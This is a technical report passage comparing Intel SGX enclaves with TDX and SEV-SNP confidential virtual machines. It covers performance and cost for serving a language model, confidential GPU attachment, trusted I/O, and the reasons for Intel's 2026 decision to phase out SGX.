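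The study also tested AMD's SEV, but on a rented server whose processor was 40.7% slower in public benchmarks. Coppolino and colleagues subtracted this figure and concluded that SEV was about 22% slower than TDX on Redis and 8.7% slower on NGINX. Because slowdowns multiply rather than add, subtraction is only a rough correction, and the results are weak evidence for choosing Intel over AMD.

### What slows a confidential virtual machine down

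Misono and colleagues made a better comparison of the two vendors because they measured each CVM against an ordinary virtual machine on the same server. They used fourth-generation EPYC and fifth-generation Xeon processors. Intel supplied the TDX machine and approved the results for publication.

| Test | SEV-SNP | TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Booting a guest with 64 GB | 102% or 231% longer, depending on the kernel | 394% longer |
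| Using 32 GB of memory for the first time | 59% longer | 92% longer |
| Using it again | Less than 5% difference | Less than 5% difference |
| Classifying images with PyTorch | 4–5% longer | 3–4% longer |
| BERT, an older language model, on the largest guest | 16% lower throughput | 18% lower throughput |
| Heavy network traffic over TCP | 21% lower throughput | 60% lower throughput |

The first two overheads occur mainly at start-up. The TDX guest took about 16 seconds to boot, compared with about 3 for the ordinary one. Accepting 32 GB of memory added another 13.9 seconds. At that rate, accepting enough memory for the company's weights would add about 6 seconds. These delays hardly matter for a server that runs for weeks, but they would matter for a service that starts a new guest whenever demand rises.

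BERT slowed down because its threads often went to sleep while waiting for one another. When a virtual processor sleeps, control passes to the hypervisor, and waking it requires another switch between the guest and the hypervisor. The TDX guest called the host 99,450 times a second. In separate tests, a simple call took about 10 microseconds longer in a TDX guest than in an ordinary one, and about 3 microseconds longer under SEV-SNP. At 10 microseconds each, BERT's calls would use only about one of the guest's 56 virtual processors. The rest of the slowdown probably came from threads waiting for a delayed thread to catch up.

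The guest can avoid these crossings by having idle processors continually check for work. This reduced BERT's overhead to 2.3% on AMD and 4.3% on Intel. But every processor then appears fully occupied to the host, so the operator can't give the idle time to other customers.

The network slowdown had a different cause. A CVM copies network data through a bounce buffer, which is memory it shares with the host, and this copying accounted for almost all of the loss. When Misono and colleagues made an ordinary virtual machine use bounce buffers, it lost 19% of its throughput on AMD and 57% on Intel, nearly as much as the CVMs. The copying also used a lot of processor time. On AMD, the guest's processors went from about 40% busy to fully busy, while on Intel they were almost fully busy even without the copying. Disk bandwidth changed little in tests that left the processors with time to spare.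 The company's server sends only a few bytes of text per token, so it should lose very little to bounce buffers after it has loaded the weights.

These results go out of date quickly. *CONFBENCH*, by De Murtas, D'Elia and colleagues, at first reported unexplained high overheads in TDX. A firmware update from Intel then made the tests run up to ten times as fast, so a TDX benchmark is hard to interpret without the firmware version.

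### Azure's figures for 2026

Microsoft's post *Closing the Azure Confidential VM Performance Gap with Intel® TDX* (18 November 2026) presents tests that Intel published in August. Intel compared TDX guests with ordinary Azure virtual machines on the same generation of Xeon processors. Each virtual machine had 16 virtual processors and 64 GB of memory, and Intel ran every test three times.

The TDX guests kept 97–99% of ordinary speed on SPEC CPU 2017, a standard set of processor tests. They kept 97% on a WordPress site served by NGINX and 86% on a PostgreSQL database. Intel describes the effect on performance as "very little", which is fair for SPEC and WordPress but not for PostgreSQL. At the same hourly price, each database transaction would cost about 16% more.

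The vendors of the service produced these numbers, so an independent test would be more convincing. The comparison also leaves out the overhead of virtualization, because both sides ran in virtual machines. The WordPress result does not show that TDX has become much better at serving web pages since 2024, because the workloads differ. Misono and colleagues served a short fixed message, while WordPress normally assembles each page, which gives the processor more work per request.

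PostgreSQL performance may improve, and Intel plans to repeat the test when a faster network path is available for these machines. Microsoft's *Advancing confidential computing with Intel TDX* announced changes to interrupts, timers and data transfers on the same day and credited them with major improvements to database operations, but gave no figures. Microsoft also demonstrated a network device that an attested guest can use without bounce buffers, at up to 400 gigabits per second.

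### Tokens and dollars for the example service

Suppose that, without protection, the company's model generates 100 tokens a second on a server that costs $1 an hour. These are round numbers chosen for illustration, not market prices. At $r$ tokens a second and a price of $p$ dollars an hour, a million tokens cost

$$\frac{10^6\,p}{3600\,r} \text{ dollars}$$

or $2.78 without protection. Applying the overheads that Chrapek and colleagues measured gives:

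| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Bare metal | 100 | $2.78 |
| Plain virtual machine | 95–98 | $2.83–2.94 |
| SGX on a physical server | 94–95 | $2.92–2.96 |
| SGX inside a virtual machine (estimate) | 89–93 | $2.97–3.13 |
| TDX | 89–94 | $2.94–3.11 |
| TDX across two processors | 76–88 | $3.16–3.65 |
| SGX across two processors, worst case | 30 | $9.17 |

The two-processor rows are based on an assumed speed of 100 tokens a second, at $1 an hour, for the same pair of processors without protection. In the last row, the 230% overhead is counted as extra time.

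Chrapek and colleagues ran their SGX enclaves directly on a physical server. Azure's SGX machines are virtual machines, so virtualization also slows workloads there. Multiplying the two measured slowdowns gives an estimated range for SGX inside a virtual machine that is almost the same as TDX's, and SGX's small speed advantage disappears.

The provider's prices could easily matter more than any of these differences. If a TDX machine cost 10% more per hour than an ordinary one, the cost would rise to $3.23–3.42 per million tokens. When Coppolino and colleagues compared Azure's prices, SGX machines were the most expensive, followed by TDX and then SEV, though they had to estimate the TDX price because it was not yet on sale.

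A GPU generates tokens much faster than a processor but costs more to rent. Chrapek and colleagues compared TDX on a processor with an Nvidia H100 in its confidential mode, calculating the processor's costs from Google's discounted prices for interruptible machines. With small batches, the GPU cost up to 100% more per token. At a batch size of 128, the two cost the same. The processor's cost advantage was also sensitive to prompt length. With a batch size of 4, doubling the prompt length turned an 86% advantage into a 10% disadvantage.

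The break-even point depends on how much the GPU itself slows down in confidential mode. Chrapek and colleagues measured a slowdown of 4.4–7.5% on an H100. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found losses of 17.7% and 21.1% with two other models. On Nvidia's newer B200, Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports losses of 1–3% with well-configured software but 30–40% with standard set-ups. A GPU that loses 20% of its speed costs about 18% more per token than one that loses 6%, so the company should test its own software before comparing prices.

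### Choosing by workload

For a model that fits on one processor, speed is a poor reason to prefer either design, so the company can choose based on security and porting work instead. The same is true of the key server, which handles so few requests that no one would notice even a slow crossing.

A CVM is the better choice for programs that constantly use the network, such as web servers and busy databases, although it can also slow them considerably. It is also better for a model spread over two processors, where SGX's poor memory placement is hard to work around. An enclave has a clear speed advantage only when the company can use a physical server and the program does a lot of arithmetic with few requests to the outside. Early SGX processors would have lacked this advantage for almost any language model because they had only 90 MB of usable memory.

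Several useful comparisons are missing. The Llama 2 study didn't include AMD. Misono and colleagues' PyTorch results suggest that SEV-SNP would perform much like TDX, but image classification uses memory differently from a language model. De Murtas and colleagues could test Arm CCA only in a simulator, which can't measure the speed of real hardware. None of these studies isolates the overhead of running a language model above an SVSM or paravisor.

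The most useful test for the company would compare the same model running in SGX inside a virtual machine, in TDX and in SEV-SNP, on current processors and at current cloud prices. It should also report the slowest tokens. Chrapek and colleagues excluded about 0.64% of their samples from some plots as outliers, but a user waiting for an answer would still notice those delays.

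## Why GPUs attach to virtual machines and not to enclaves

A CPU can run the language-model company's 7-billion-parameter model in either design, but larger models and heavier traffic need a GPU. Nvidia built the confidential mode of its H100 GPU to work with CVMs, not enclaves. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) says that this mode also needs a technology such as TDX or SEV on the processor. GPUs attach to CVMs rather than enclaves mainly because a GPU needs a kernel driver.

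### Drivers, registers and direct memory access

When PyTorch multiplies two matrices on a GPU, it calls CUDA, Nvidia's library for GPU programs. CUDA writes commands into a buffer in main memory, adds the buffer's address to a queue, and signals the GPU to fetch the commands. This requires a kernel driver, which starts the GPU and sets up its memory and queues, and mapped registers, which are GPU controls that the processor reads and writes as if they were memory. It also requires direct memory access (DMA), which lets the GPU read and write main memory without involving the processor.

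An SGX enclave runs in user mode, so it can't contain a kernel driver. The operator's kernel would have to load the driver, which would control the GPU and could read the weights in GPU memory.

The registers are outside the enclave too. An enclave can write to ordinary memory, so it could write to registers that the operating system maps for it. But SGX checks address mappings only for the enclave's own pages, so a hostile operating system could map ordinary memory in place of the registers and imitate a GPU.

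The strongest barrier to attaching a GPU to an SGX enclave is that the processor blocks direct memory access (DMA) to enclave memory from all devices. SGX has no instruction that lets an enclave grant access to a trusted GPU.

A CVM contains a whole kernel, so when the hypervisor assigns it a GPU, which is called passthrough, Nvidia's driver can run inside the guest as it would on any server. In the first CVMs, the hardware treated every device as part of the host, so register accesses and DMA went through shared memory that the operator could see. But the driver inside the guest was trusted and could encrypt data before sending it to the GPU.

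In principle, an enclave could also encrypt data and leave it in ordinary memory for a GPU to collect. The parts of Nvidia's driver that negotiate keys and control the GPU would have to run inside the enclave, and Nvidia would have to support the result. Researchers tried other approaches before Nvidia had a product. Graviton changed the GPU's command processor, but its developers could test it only in emulation. HIX changed the connection between processor and GPU, but didn't protect against physical attacks on that connection or on GPU memory. SGX's design and Nvidia's choice of what to build both help explain why enclaves lack a standard way to use a GPU.

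### An attested GPU and a bounce buffer

Nvidia's first confidential GPUs were the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Gu and colleagues reconstructed how one joins a CVM by modifying the open parts of the driver and recording what passed through them:

1. The host assigns the GPU to the guest. The GPU checks Nvidia's signatures on its firmware before running it.
2. The guest's driver and a controller on the GPU agree on a secret using SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating devices. They derive separate keys from it for different channels and directions.
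3. The GPU blocks the host from its protected memory and from most of its registers.
4. Software in the guest requests a signed report from the GPU, checks the certificates and compares the measurements with Nvidia's reference values. If they match, the guest can mark the GPU as ready for work.

To load the weights, the guest encrypts them in private memory and copies the ciphertext to a bounce buffer. The GPU fetches the ciphertext by DMA and decrypts it into protected memory. Each transfer uses a new counter value, so the operator can't replay an old transfer.

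Passthrough alone gives none of this protection. *Distilled Large Language Model in Confidential Computing Environment for System-on-Chip Design* (2025) attached an ordinary GPU to a TDX guest. That set-up was the fastest of the three it tested, but the data crossed to the GPU unencrypted.

Gu and colleagues also looked for gaps in the H100's protection. They read every register address in a 16 MB range from the host. With protection on, 1,042 of about 4.2 million reads returned a value other than zero or an error code, and Nvidia hasn't published what those registers do. The driver encrypted the contents of its commands to the GPU's controller but not the surrounding metadata, so an operator could see when the driver made calls, infer some of their types, and possibly repeat or drop them by changing queue pointers. None of this exposed a model's weights, but the researchers couldn't fully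 check the path that carries them because much of CUDA is closed source.

### Where the bounce buffer costs time

Asad and Grunseid traced the speed losses on Nvidia's B200 to particular steps. Protected copying to the GPU ran at 3.5 to 10 GB/s in different tests, compared with 51.6 GB/s without protection. Encryption for each GPU uses only one processor core at a time, and adding threads made it slower. At these speeds, the company's 14 GB of weights would take 1.4 to 4 seconds to load instead of 0.3, but a server loads them only at start-up.

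The larger cost comes from sending commands. Each submission took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45, because it crosses an encrypted channel to the GPU's controller. If the software makes $n$ submissions for each step of text generation, the step takes longer by about

$$\Delta t \approx n \times 12\ \mu\text{s}$$

The serving library vLLM made about 185 submissions per step, for a predicted delay of 2.2 milliseconds. The measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds, and throughput fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens a second. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a series of GPU operations as a "CUDA graph" and submitting them together. In a synthetic test, protection made a step take 2.41 times as long when the program submitted each operation separately, but only 1.04 times as long when it submitted them as a single graph.

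Copying each new token back from the GPU also reduced throughput. Serving software normally does this while the GPU works on the next step. In confidential mode, all other work had to wait for the copy, which lowered throughput by 34–39% with one popular library. A patch that moved the copying to a separate worker removed nearly all of the loss.

A CVM can also use several GPUs, as *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes. Early software for the H100 allowed only one GPU per CVM. A later mode allowed more but left the NVLink connections between them unencrypted for speed. The B200 encrypts NVLink. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, this encryption reduced NVLink bandwidth by 10–18% and accounted for the 10–13% slowdown they measured in training on eight GPUs. The company's model fits on one GPU, so it would avoid this slowdown.

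### Admitting a device to private memory

Trusted I/O removes the bounce buffer by letting the guest admit a device to its private memory. It relies on TDISP, an industry standard for PCIe, the bus that connects processors to GPUs and network cards. AMD (2023), in *AMD SEV-TIO*, describes how its version works:

1. The secure processor authenticates the device over SPDM. They agree on keys that encrypt traffic on the PCIe link and reveal any tampering.
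2. The hypervisor assigns the device to the guest, and the device locks its configuration. The host can no longer change settings such as where the registers appear in memory.
3. The guest checks the device's certificates, its firmware measurements and a report of where its registers are.
4. If the guest accepts the device, the secure processor marks the register pages as validated and records the device's owner in a table that the hypervisor can't change.

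From then on, the device can access the guest's private pages by DMA. The IOMMU, the hardware that translates addresses for devices, looks up the device's owner and checks each page against the reverse map table, just as the processor does for the guest's own accesses. The record also includes a VMPL, so the company could give a GPU the same access as Linux at VMPL2 while keeping it away from the virtual TPM's keys at VMPL0.

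Intel's TDX Connect uses the same standards, but the TDX module controls the device's access. Wu explains in *Exploring IO Support for Virtualization Based Trusted Execution Environment* (2022) that the IOMMU reuses the secure tables that already translate the guest's private addresses. The hypervisor therefore can't redirect a GPU's reads, just as it can't redirect the guest's. On Arm, the Realm Management Monitor similarly controls access by devices assigned to a realm.

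Trusted I/O also requires the guest to trust the device more. With a bounce buffer, a network card gets only the data that the guest copies out, which is usually encrypted already. A flaw in the card's firmware could expose more under trusted I/O, including any private memory that the guest has opened to the card. The added risk is smaller for a GPU, since it has to hold the weights and prompts unencrypted anyway.

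### What customers could use in late 2026

Processor support for trusted I/O is ahead of software support. AMD lists trusted I/O as a feature of its EPYC 9005 processors. *Announcing Intel® TDX Connect Support on Intel® Xeon® 6*, by Intel's AnandP, predicted in 2025 that operating systems and devices would probably not be fully ready until later that year. In June 2026, Techtime's *Intel Israel and Microsoft Remove a Key Limitation in Secured Cloud* still described TDX Connect as something Intel's team was building.

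Linux gained basic support for device authentication and PCIe encryption in version 6.19, in February 2026. A patch series from that month, *PCI/TSM: coco/sev-guest* (Kardashevskiy, 2026), sets out four phases of work, which developers for AMD, Intel, Arm and RISC-V processors are coordinating. The series covers the second phase, locking and accepting a device. Direct access to private memory comes in the third phase and full device attestation in the fourth.

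GPU support also lagged. According to release notes for Nvidia's driver version 590, cited by Gu and colleagues, both Hopper and Blackwell (the B200's generation) support only encrypted transfers through bounce buffers. Asad and Grunseid's B200 tests, published in June 2026, ran on a newer driver and still used bounce buffers.

Microsoft's post of 18 November 2026, *Advancing confidential computing with Intel TDX*, reports the most advanced public demonstration of trusted I/O. Microsoft used TDISP to connect a confidential guest to Azure Boost, its own networking and storage hardware, and reached up to 400 gigabits per second (50 GB/s). That is at least five times the speed of the encrypted copies to the B200. *Powering Modern Cloud Workloads with Azure Boost* (Uritsky, 2025) gives the same maximum for ordinary virtual machines with that generation of hardware. The demonstration is good evidence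 that trusted I/O can be fast, but the device was not a GPU, and a peak speed doesn't show how a real application would perform.

| Feature on Azure | Status in November 2026 | How data reaches the device |
|---|---|---|
| TDX guests running AI on the CPU | Generally available | No GPU needed |
| SEV-SNP guests with an H100 GPU | Generally available | Encrypted, through bounce buffers |
| Confidential bare-metal servers with Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs | Technology preview | Over encrypted links |
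| TDX guest with a trusted Azure Boost network device | Demonstrated | Directly to and from private memory |

The generally available machines can't gain trusted I/O through a software update alone, because their processors are one generation too old. Azure's TDX guests run on fifth-generation Xeon processors, which came before Xeon 6, and its H100 guests run on fourth-generation EPYC processors, which came before the 9005 series. A company that rents a confidential GPU from Azure today should plan for bounce buffers and tune its software for them.

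A confidential GPU needs a trusted kernel to run its driver, but that kernel doesn't have to be in a virtual machine. In the Vera Rubin preview, the customer's operating system runs directly on the physical machine, without a hypervisor. The trusted computing base includes that operating system but excludes the operator. Microsoft planned to demonstrate a 397-billion-parameter model on four GPUs in this configuration, and lists support for CVMs as future work.

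### Do accelerators settle the question for AI?

A company that needs a GPU and must keep its model weights secret has to use a confidential virtual machine (CVM) rather than an enclave. Training and serving the largest models both have these requirements. An SGX enclave can send work to an untrusted GPU and check the results, as Slalom does, but the GPU's owner sees the weights. Even EnclaveX, which checks individual programs before giving them keys, relies on a CVM to reach its GPU.

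CPU inference is an exception. The Llama 2 tests in *Confidential LLM Inference* showed that a CPU enclave can be fast enough for a small model, and that a CPU can cost less than a confidential GPU for small batches. *Distilled Large Language Model in Confidential Computing Environment for System-on-Chip Design* found that small models in a TDX guest could match the speed of ordinary set-ups when they had enough memory. In *Announcing general availability of Azure Intel® TDX confidential VMs* (2026), Microsoft promotes its TDX machines for CPU inference, citing the processors' built-in matrix instructions. A company with a small model and few users can choose either design, but if it expects to outgrow the CPU, starting with a CVM will save it from porting the service twice.

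Other parts of an AI service don't need a GPU. The company's key server, for example, can run in an enclave and send the decryption key for the model weights to a CVM once both the CVM and its GPU pass attestation. An enclave can also verify a GPU. SAGE, a research system that Gu and colleagues describe, used SGX to do this for a GPU that had no confidential mode.

Schambach and colleagues note that TDX itself depends on an SGX enclave, the quoting enclave, which is used only to protect the key that signs a TDX guest's reports. On the Intel machines in these tests, a customer who checks that a confidential GPU is attached to a genuine TDX guest therefore also relies on SGX.

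## Why the industry moved to whole-VM isolation

Intel and AMD designed their first isolation products for different customers. SGX shipped in 2015 in processors for personal computers, where a film player could use it to hide disc-decryption keys from the computer's owner. AMD announced SEV in 2016 and released it in 2017 in its first EPYC server processors. SGX protected only programs that a developer had adapted to it, whereas a hosting company could turn SEV on for virtual machines it already rented out.

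AMD's early design, SEV, was no more secure than Intel's SGX. In 2018, the SEVered attack let a hypervisor read all of an SEV guest's memory, and AMD needed new hardware to prevent it. The Foreshadow attack broke SGX the same year, but Intel could fix existing processors with updates. A customer who cared only about keeping the host's operator out still had good reason to prefer SGX.

### From 2019 to 2025

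In 2019, Intel announced that it would give its SGX development kit to the new Confidential Computing Consortium to make enclaves easier to develop and deploy (Wigle, 2019, *Intel Editorial*).

In 2020, Google Cloud began renting out SEV virtual machines, and Intel published its first TDX specifications. Intel had therefore decided by then to build whole-VM isolation too, so later events cannot explain its decision. Microsoft was meanwhile renting out enclaves. Its Azure DCsv2 machines ran on small, entry-level Xeon processors because Intel's mainstream server chips did not yet support SGX.

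In 2021, Intel dropped SGX from new consumer processors, starting with the 11th Core generation, and brought it to mainstream servers with up to 512 GB of protected memory per processor. Azure's DCsv3 machines used these server chips. Microsoft later set 30 June 2026 as the retirement date for the older DCsv2 machines, but this is weak evidence that it was giving up on enclaves, since DCsv3 offered the same protection with far more memory.

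AMD began selling SEV-SNP the same year. Azure made SEV-SNP virtual machines generally available in 2022, and Amazon Web Services added them in 2023. TDX came later, with its first previews at four cloud providers in early 2023 (Intel, 2024). Dark Reading reported at the time that SGX had until then been a critical part of Azure's confidential computing, and that TDX covered a wider range of applications.

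Intel charged some customers extra for SGX on the processors that introduced TDX. Killian's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* lists SGX among the features that Intel On Demand locked on some fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons. Server owners could buy a license for each feature or pay more upfront for an unlocked processor. Maruccia's *Intel has abandoned its controversial "On Demand" processor technology* describes a third option, paying by use. Neither article lists TDX among the locked features. Intel left On Demand out of Xeon 6 and archived the scheme's software project on 10 November 2025.

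### The announcement of October 2026

On 9 October 2026, Intel announced that Diamond Rapids, also called Xeon 7, would be the last Xeon generation with SGX. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s and concentrate on TDX. SecurityLab's *Конец эпохи SGX* (2026), from a Russian security news site, adds that this support includes security updates.

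Comptoir Hardware's *Après l'avoir abandonné, Intel réintroduira le SMT en 2028* (2026) gives 2027 as the planned release date for Diamond Rapids and 2028 for the next generation, Coral Rapids, which should therefore be the first without SGX. A company could buy a new SGX server in 2027 and find that Intel's support ends before the server wears out.

Intel's stated reasons were commercial and practical. *英特尔 SGX 时代进入倒计时，Diamond Rapids 成最后一代支持的至强处理器*, IT之家's Chinese summary of the Tom's Hardware article, reports Intel as saying that TDX scales better, is easier to deploy and fits the way customers would run confidential computing at scale. These reasons don't include the published attacks on SGX. The omission doesn't show that the attacks played no part, because a company that still sells SGX and promises to support it for years has little reason to advertise its flaws.

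Intel also set out what it plans to add to TDX:

- **Trusted I/O.** TDX Connect will extend protection to data moving between a guest and its GPUs or other devices.
- **Post-quantum cryptography.** Intel wants methods that should still be secure against an attacker with a quantum computer.
- **Stronger attestation.** Intel plans to improve how a customer checks a protected environment before sending it secrets.
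- **AI agents and GPUs.** Several agents on a shared server could each run in a separate protected virtual machine. Intel is also working with Nvidia to coordinate protection on processors and GPUs.

Azure, Google Cloud, IBM Cloud, Alibaba Cloud and Volcano Cloud already offered TDX. Red Hat, Canonical and VMware were adding support to their software for running virtual machines in private data centres.

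Earlier in 2026, Intel was still presenting SGX and TDX as a pair. It promoted SGX for isolating applications and TDX for isolating virtual machines (Jacobs, *Intel launches Xeon 6+ Clearwater Forest with 288 E-cores on 18A node*), and its platform security report divides them the same way (Intel, 2026). A customer who relied on Intel's product descriptions would have had little warning that this would change.

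### Which explanations fit the dates

By 2020 Intel had decided to build TDX, and in 2026 it decided to stop offering SGX alongside it. Some explanations apply to only one of these decisions.

| Explanation | First clear evidence | Early enough to explain TDX? | Helps explain the end of SGX? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers sell and manage virtual machines | Before SGX | Yes | Yes |
| Enclaves require work on existing programs | 2014, with Haven | Yes | Yes |
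| Enclaves had too little memory | 2015 | Yes | No, because Intel raised the limit in 2021 |
| AMD offered whole-VM isolation | 2016 | Yes | Probably |
| Researchers broke SGX | 2018 | Yes | Weakly, because many attacks also affect TDX |
| Confidential GPUs work only with CVMs | 2022 | No | Yes |
| Intel charged extra for SGX | 2023 | No | Very little |

The memory limit is the easiest explanation to test, because Intel removed it and kept selling SGX for five more years. If the limit had been the main obstacle, enclaves should have become much more popular after 2021. Perhaps they did for some uses, but not enough for Intel to keep them.

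Porting also became easier in 2021, when Gramine had its first production release. Until then, companies with large programs had faced both too little memory and a lot of porting work. Both problems eased in the year that SEV-SNP went on sale, so the improved SGX immediately had to compete with a technology that ran the same programs in an ordinary Linux guest. El Destape's *Computación confidencial*, an October 2026 article based on an interview with Intel technologist Raghuram Yeluri, still contrasts SGX, which requires adapted applications, with TDX, which does not. SecurityLab calls the need to adapt applications SGX's main problem, particularly for customers with thousands of virtual servers.

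### Why clouds preferred virtual machines

The cloud provider also had to manage whatever its customers ran, including moving it off a server that needed repair. For ordinary virtual machines, a common method, pre-copy, copies a guest's memory while the guest runs, then copies the pages that changed in the meantime, and pauses the guest only for the last few. Another method, post-copy, starts the guest on the new server before all its memory has been copied and fetches the remaining pages as the guest needs them.

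*ConstMig* (2023) explains that neither method works for SGX programs, because of the limits SGX places on access to enclave memory. Cloud providers instead have to stop the program, copy everything and start it again. If an enclave holds $S$ bytes and the network carries $B$ bytes a second, the pause lasts at least

$$t \geq \frac{S}{B}$$

A 100-gigabit link carries 12.5 GB a second, so copying an early enclave with 90 MB of memory would have taken about 7 milliseconds. Copying the language-model company's enclave, with 151 GB of weights and conversations, would take at least 12 seconds, not counting encryption. Raising the memory limit therefore made SGX better for machine learning but harder for a cloud provider to manage.

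*ConstMig* presents a way to move large enclaves with almost no pause, so the problem was solvable. But it was a research prototype, and it appeared in the year TDX reached its first cloud customers. TDX also lacked live migration at first, and Intel added it in a later version of the TDX module. TDX's advantage was that Intel could build migration into trusted code that every guest shared.

Cloud providers' preference for virtual machines is closely tied to the work of porting software, because any design that protected something smaller required extra work from both customers and providers.

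### Attacks, AMD and accelerators

Attacks on SGX came early enough to influence the design of TDX, but Intel's later decisions don't suggest that it moved away from SGX for security reasons. Foreshadow appeared in 2018 and SGAxe in 2020, yet Intel extended SGX to mainstream servers in 2021. TDX also runs on the same processors and shares some of their flaws. Google engineers reviewing TDX found five vulnerabilities and 35 other weaknesses and possible improvements, according to Neowin's *On Windows Patch day, Google helped Intel improve a major security feature*.

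The cheap physical attacks of 2025 came too late to explain the move to TDX, and they give no reason to prefer it to SGX. Ars Technica's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* describes them as threatening Intel's, AMD's and Nvidia's protections. They probably damaged SGX's reputation more among blockchain developers, whose networks often run on machines owned by strangers. In *Intel SGX seems dead for blockchain applications*, a discussion on the Polkadot blockchain project's forum, one developer imagined a delivery company breaking every processor on its way to a known SGX user. The suggested defense was to buy processors with cash from shops in random cities. Another participant pointed out that the latest attacks also affected TDX and SEV-SNP.

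Competition from AMD fits the dates better. LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) argues that Intel has implicitly admitted, after nine years, that AMD made the better choice for hosting companies. Nine years earlier was 2017, when SEV first shipped. By early 2026, AMD had 33.2% of x86 server processor sales by unit and 46.2% by revenue, according to Mercury Research figures cited by Comptoir Hardware. These figures show that Intel could not safely ignore a feature that AMD's cloud customers were using, though not that SEV won the sales, since customers also choose AMD for speed and price.

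Confidential GPUs help explain why Intel is investing in TDX now, since they need a trusted kernel to run their drivers. They can't explain why Intel started TDX, because Nvidia announced its first confidential GPU two years after the TDX specifications. Other accelerators are also adding confidential computing. On 9 November 2026, AMD (2026) announced that its processors and SEV would support the first of Google's own AI chips (TPUs) to offer it. The announcement came a month after Intel's decision, so it didn't cause that decision, but it is evidence of where the market was heading.

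The fee for SGX probably mattered least. It applied to only some processors from two generations and began after Intel had designed TDX. It may have discouraged a few companies from trying enclaves on their own servers.

The best-supported explanation is that enclaves required too much of customers and cloud providers, and that AMD had shown there was an alternative. Cloud providers could test this directly with their yearly figures for how many SGX, SEV-SNP and TDX machines customers rented.

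### The enclave that signs TDX reports

Ending SGX also leaves Intel with a technical problem, because TDX has depended on it for remote attestation. *ビットとバイトを超えて*, the Japanese edition of an IBM Cloud article, describes the process, which closely follows SGX's own. An attestation program in the guest requests a report from the TDX module through a Linux device file, `/dev/tdx-guest`. An SGX enclave on the host, called the quoting enclave, then signs the report so that a remote key server can check it. Intel also reused SGX's certificates. According to Intel's documentation, one service for storing certificates locally supports both technologies.

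An SGX quoting enclave signs TDX reports, so a flaw that exposes the enclave's signing key also affects TDX customers who have never written an enclave. The TEE.fail attack forged both SGX and TDX reports this way.

Those customers need Intel to keep fixing SGX as long as their servers rely on it. Coral Rapids will need another way to sign quotes. IT之家 mentions stronger attestation among Intel's plans but doesn't name the component that will sign the quotes.

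AMD's secure processor signs SEV-SNP reports, so Intel could similarly give the signing key to firmware. Intel could also put the signing code in a small protected guest, or keep enclaves for its own code only. The choice will affect customers, because whatever holds the key becomes part of the trusted computing base of every TDX guest on the machine.

### Who still relies on enclaves

SGX still has many users. *CCX* lists private communication, payment processing, privacy-focused advertising and confidential cloud services among its current uses, and attributes SGX's popularity to how little code users have to trust. IBM's *Beyond bits and bytes* recommends SGX for protecting particular parts of an application, and TDX for protecting a whole virtual machine without changing the customer's code.

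The messaging service Signal is one of the best-known users of SGX enclaves. Ars Technica names it among the services that use protected environments to safeguard secrets in the cloud. When a Signal user looks for friends, the app sends phone numbers from the user's address book to an SGX enclave, which compares them with the numbers of registered users. The app checks the enclave's measurement before sending the numbers, so users don't have to trust Signal's staff with their address books.

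Signal could run the same program in a CVM, but it would have to show that its own administrators can't log in to the guest. The measurement would have to cover an operating system as well as the matching program, and outside reviewers would need to be able to rebuild the whole image.

Organizations that pool data have a similar problem. Intel cites the University of California, San Francisco, which used an SGX-based service to test AI algorithms for medical devices on data from several sources. The service kept patients' records private and protected the algorithms. With an enclave, each participant can check one program, but with a CVM they also have to check the guest around it, or trust whoever built and administers that guest.

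Suppose the company's key server has 5,000 lines of code. With Gramine-TDX, the kernel and TDX module would add about 102,000 lines of trusted code, 20 times the size of the program. With the Linux guest that Misono and colleagues measured, the kernel and firmware would add about 3.1 million, more than 600 times its size. These ratios overstate the difference between a VM and an enclave, because an enclave also needs a runtime and firmware, but moving to a VM still adds the most trusted code relative to program size when the program is small.

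Users who want to leave SGX have several options, though only one is an established product:

| Option | What it adds or changes | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay with SGX | Nothing until Intel's support ends | Supported into the early 2030s |
| Containers in a TDX guest | A guest operating system and the TDX module | TDX is on sale; tools vary |
| Gramine-TDX | A small kernel and the TDX module | Research prototype |
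| NestedSGX on AMD | A monitor in the guest's most privileged layer | Research prototype |
| CCX on Arm | Firmware that recreates SGX | Research prototype |

Intel recommends the second option and has published a guide to it, according to SecurityLab. Fortanix, which built its key-management service on SGX, is already preparing for this route. Fortanix's *Deploy Confidential Container Workloads on Intel TDX Platform (Beta)* describes a tool that converts customers' container images to run in TDX guests. This suggests that Fortanix wants to support TDX, but it doesn't show that the company plans to move its existing key-management service.

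CCX would save developers the most work because it runs SGX programs on Arm processors without changes to their source code. NestedSGX can run many existing SGX programs on AMD processors. Both would continue to isolate individual programs after Intel stops making hardware for that purpose.

Staying with SGX is reasonable for a few years, as long as Intel continues to fix new flaws. Once updates stop, a newly discovered flaw could expose an enclave's secrets on every remaining machine, and changing the enclave's code might not prevent it. Services that store long-lived secrets, such as master keys, need to move them off SGX and replace the keys before updates stop.
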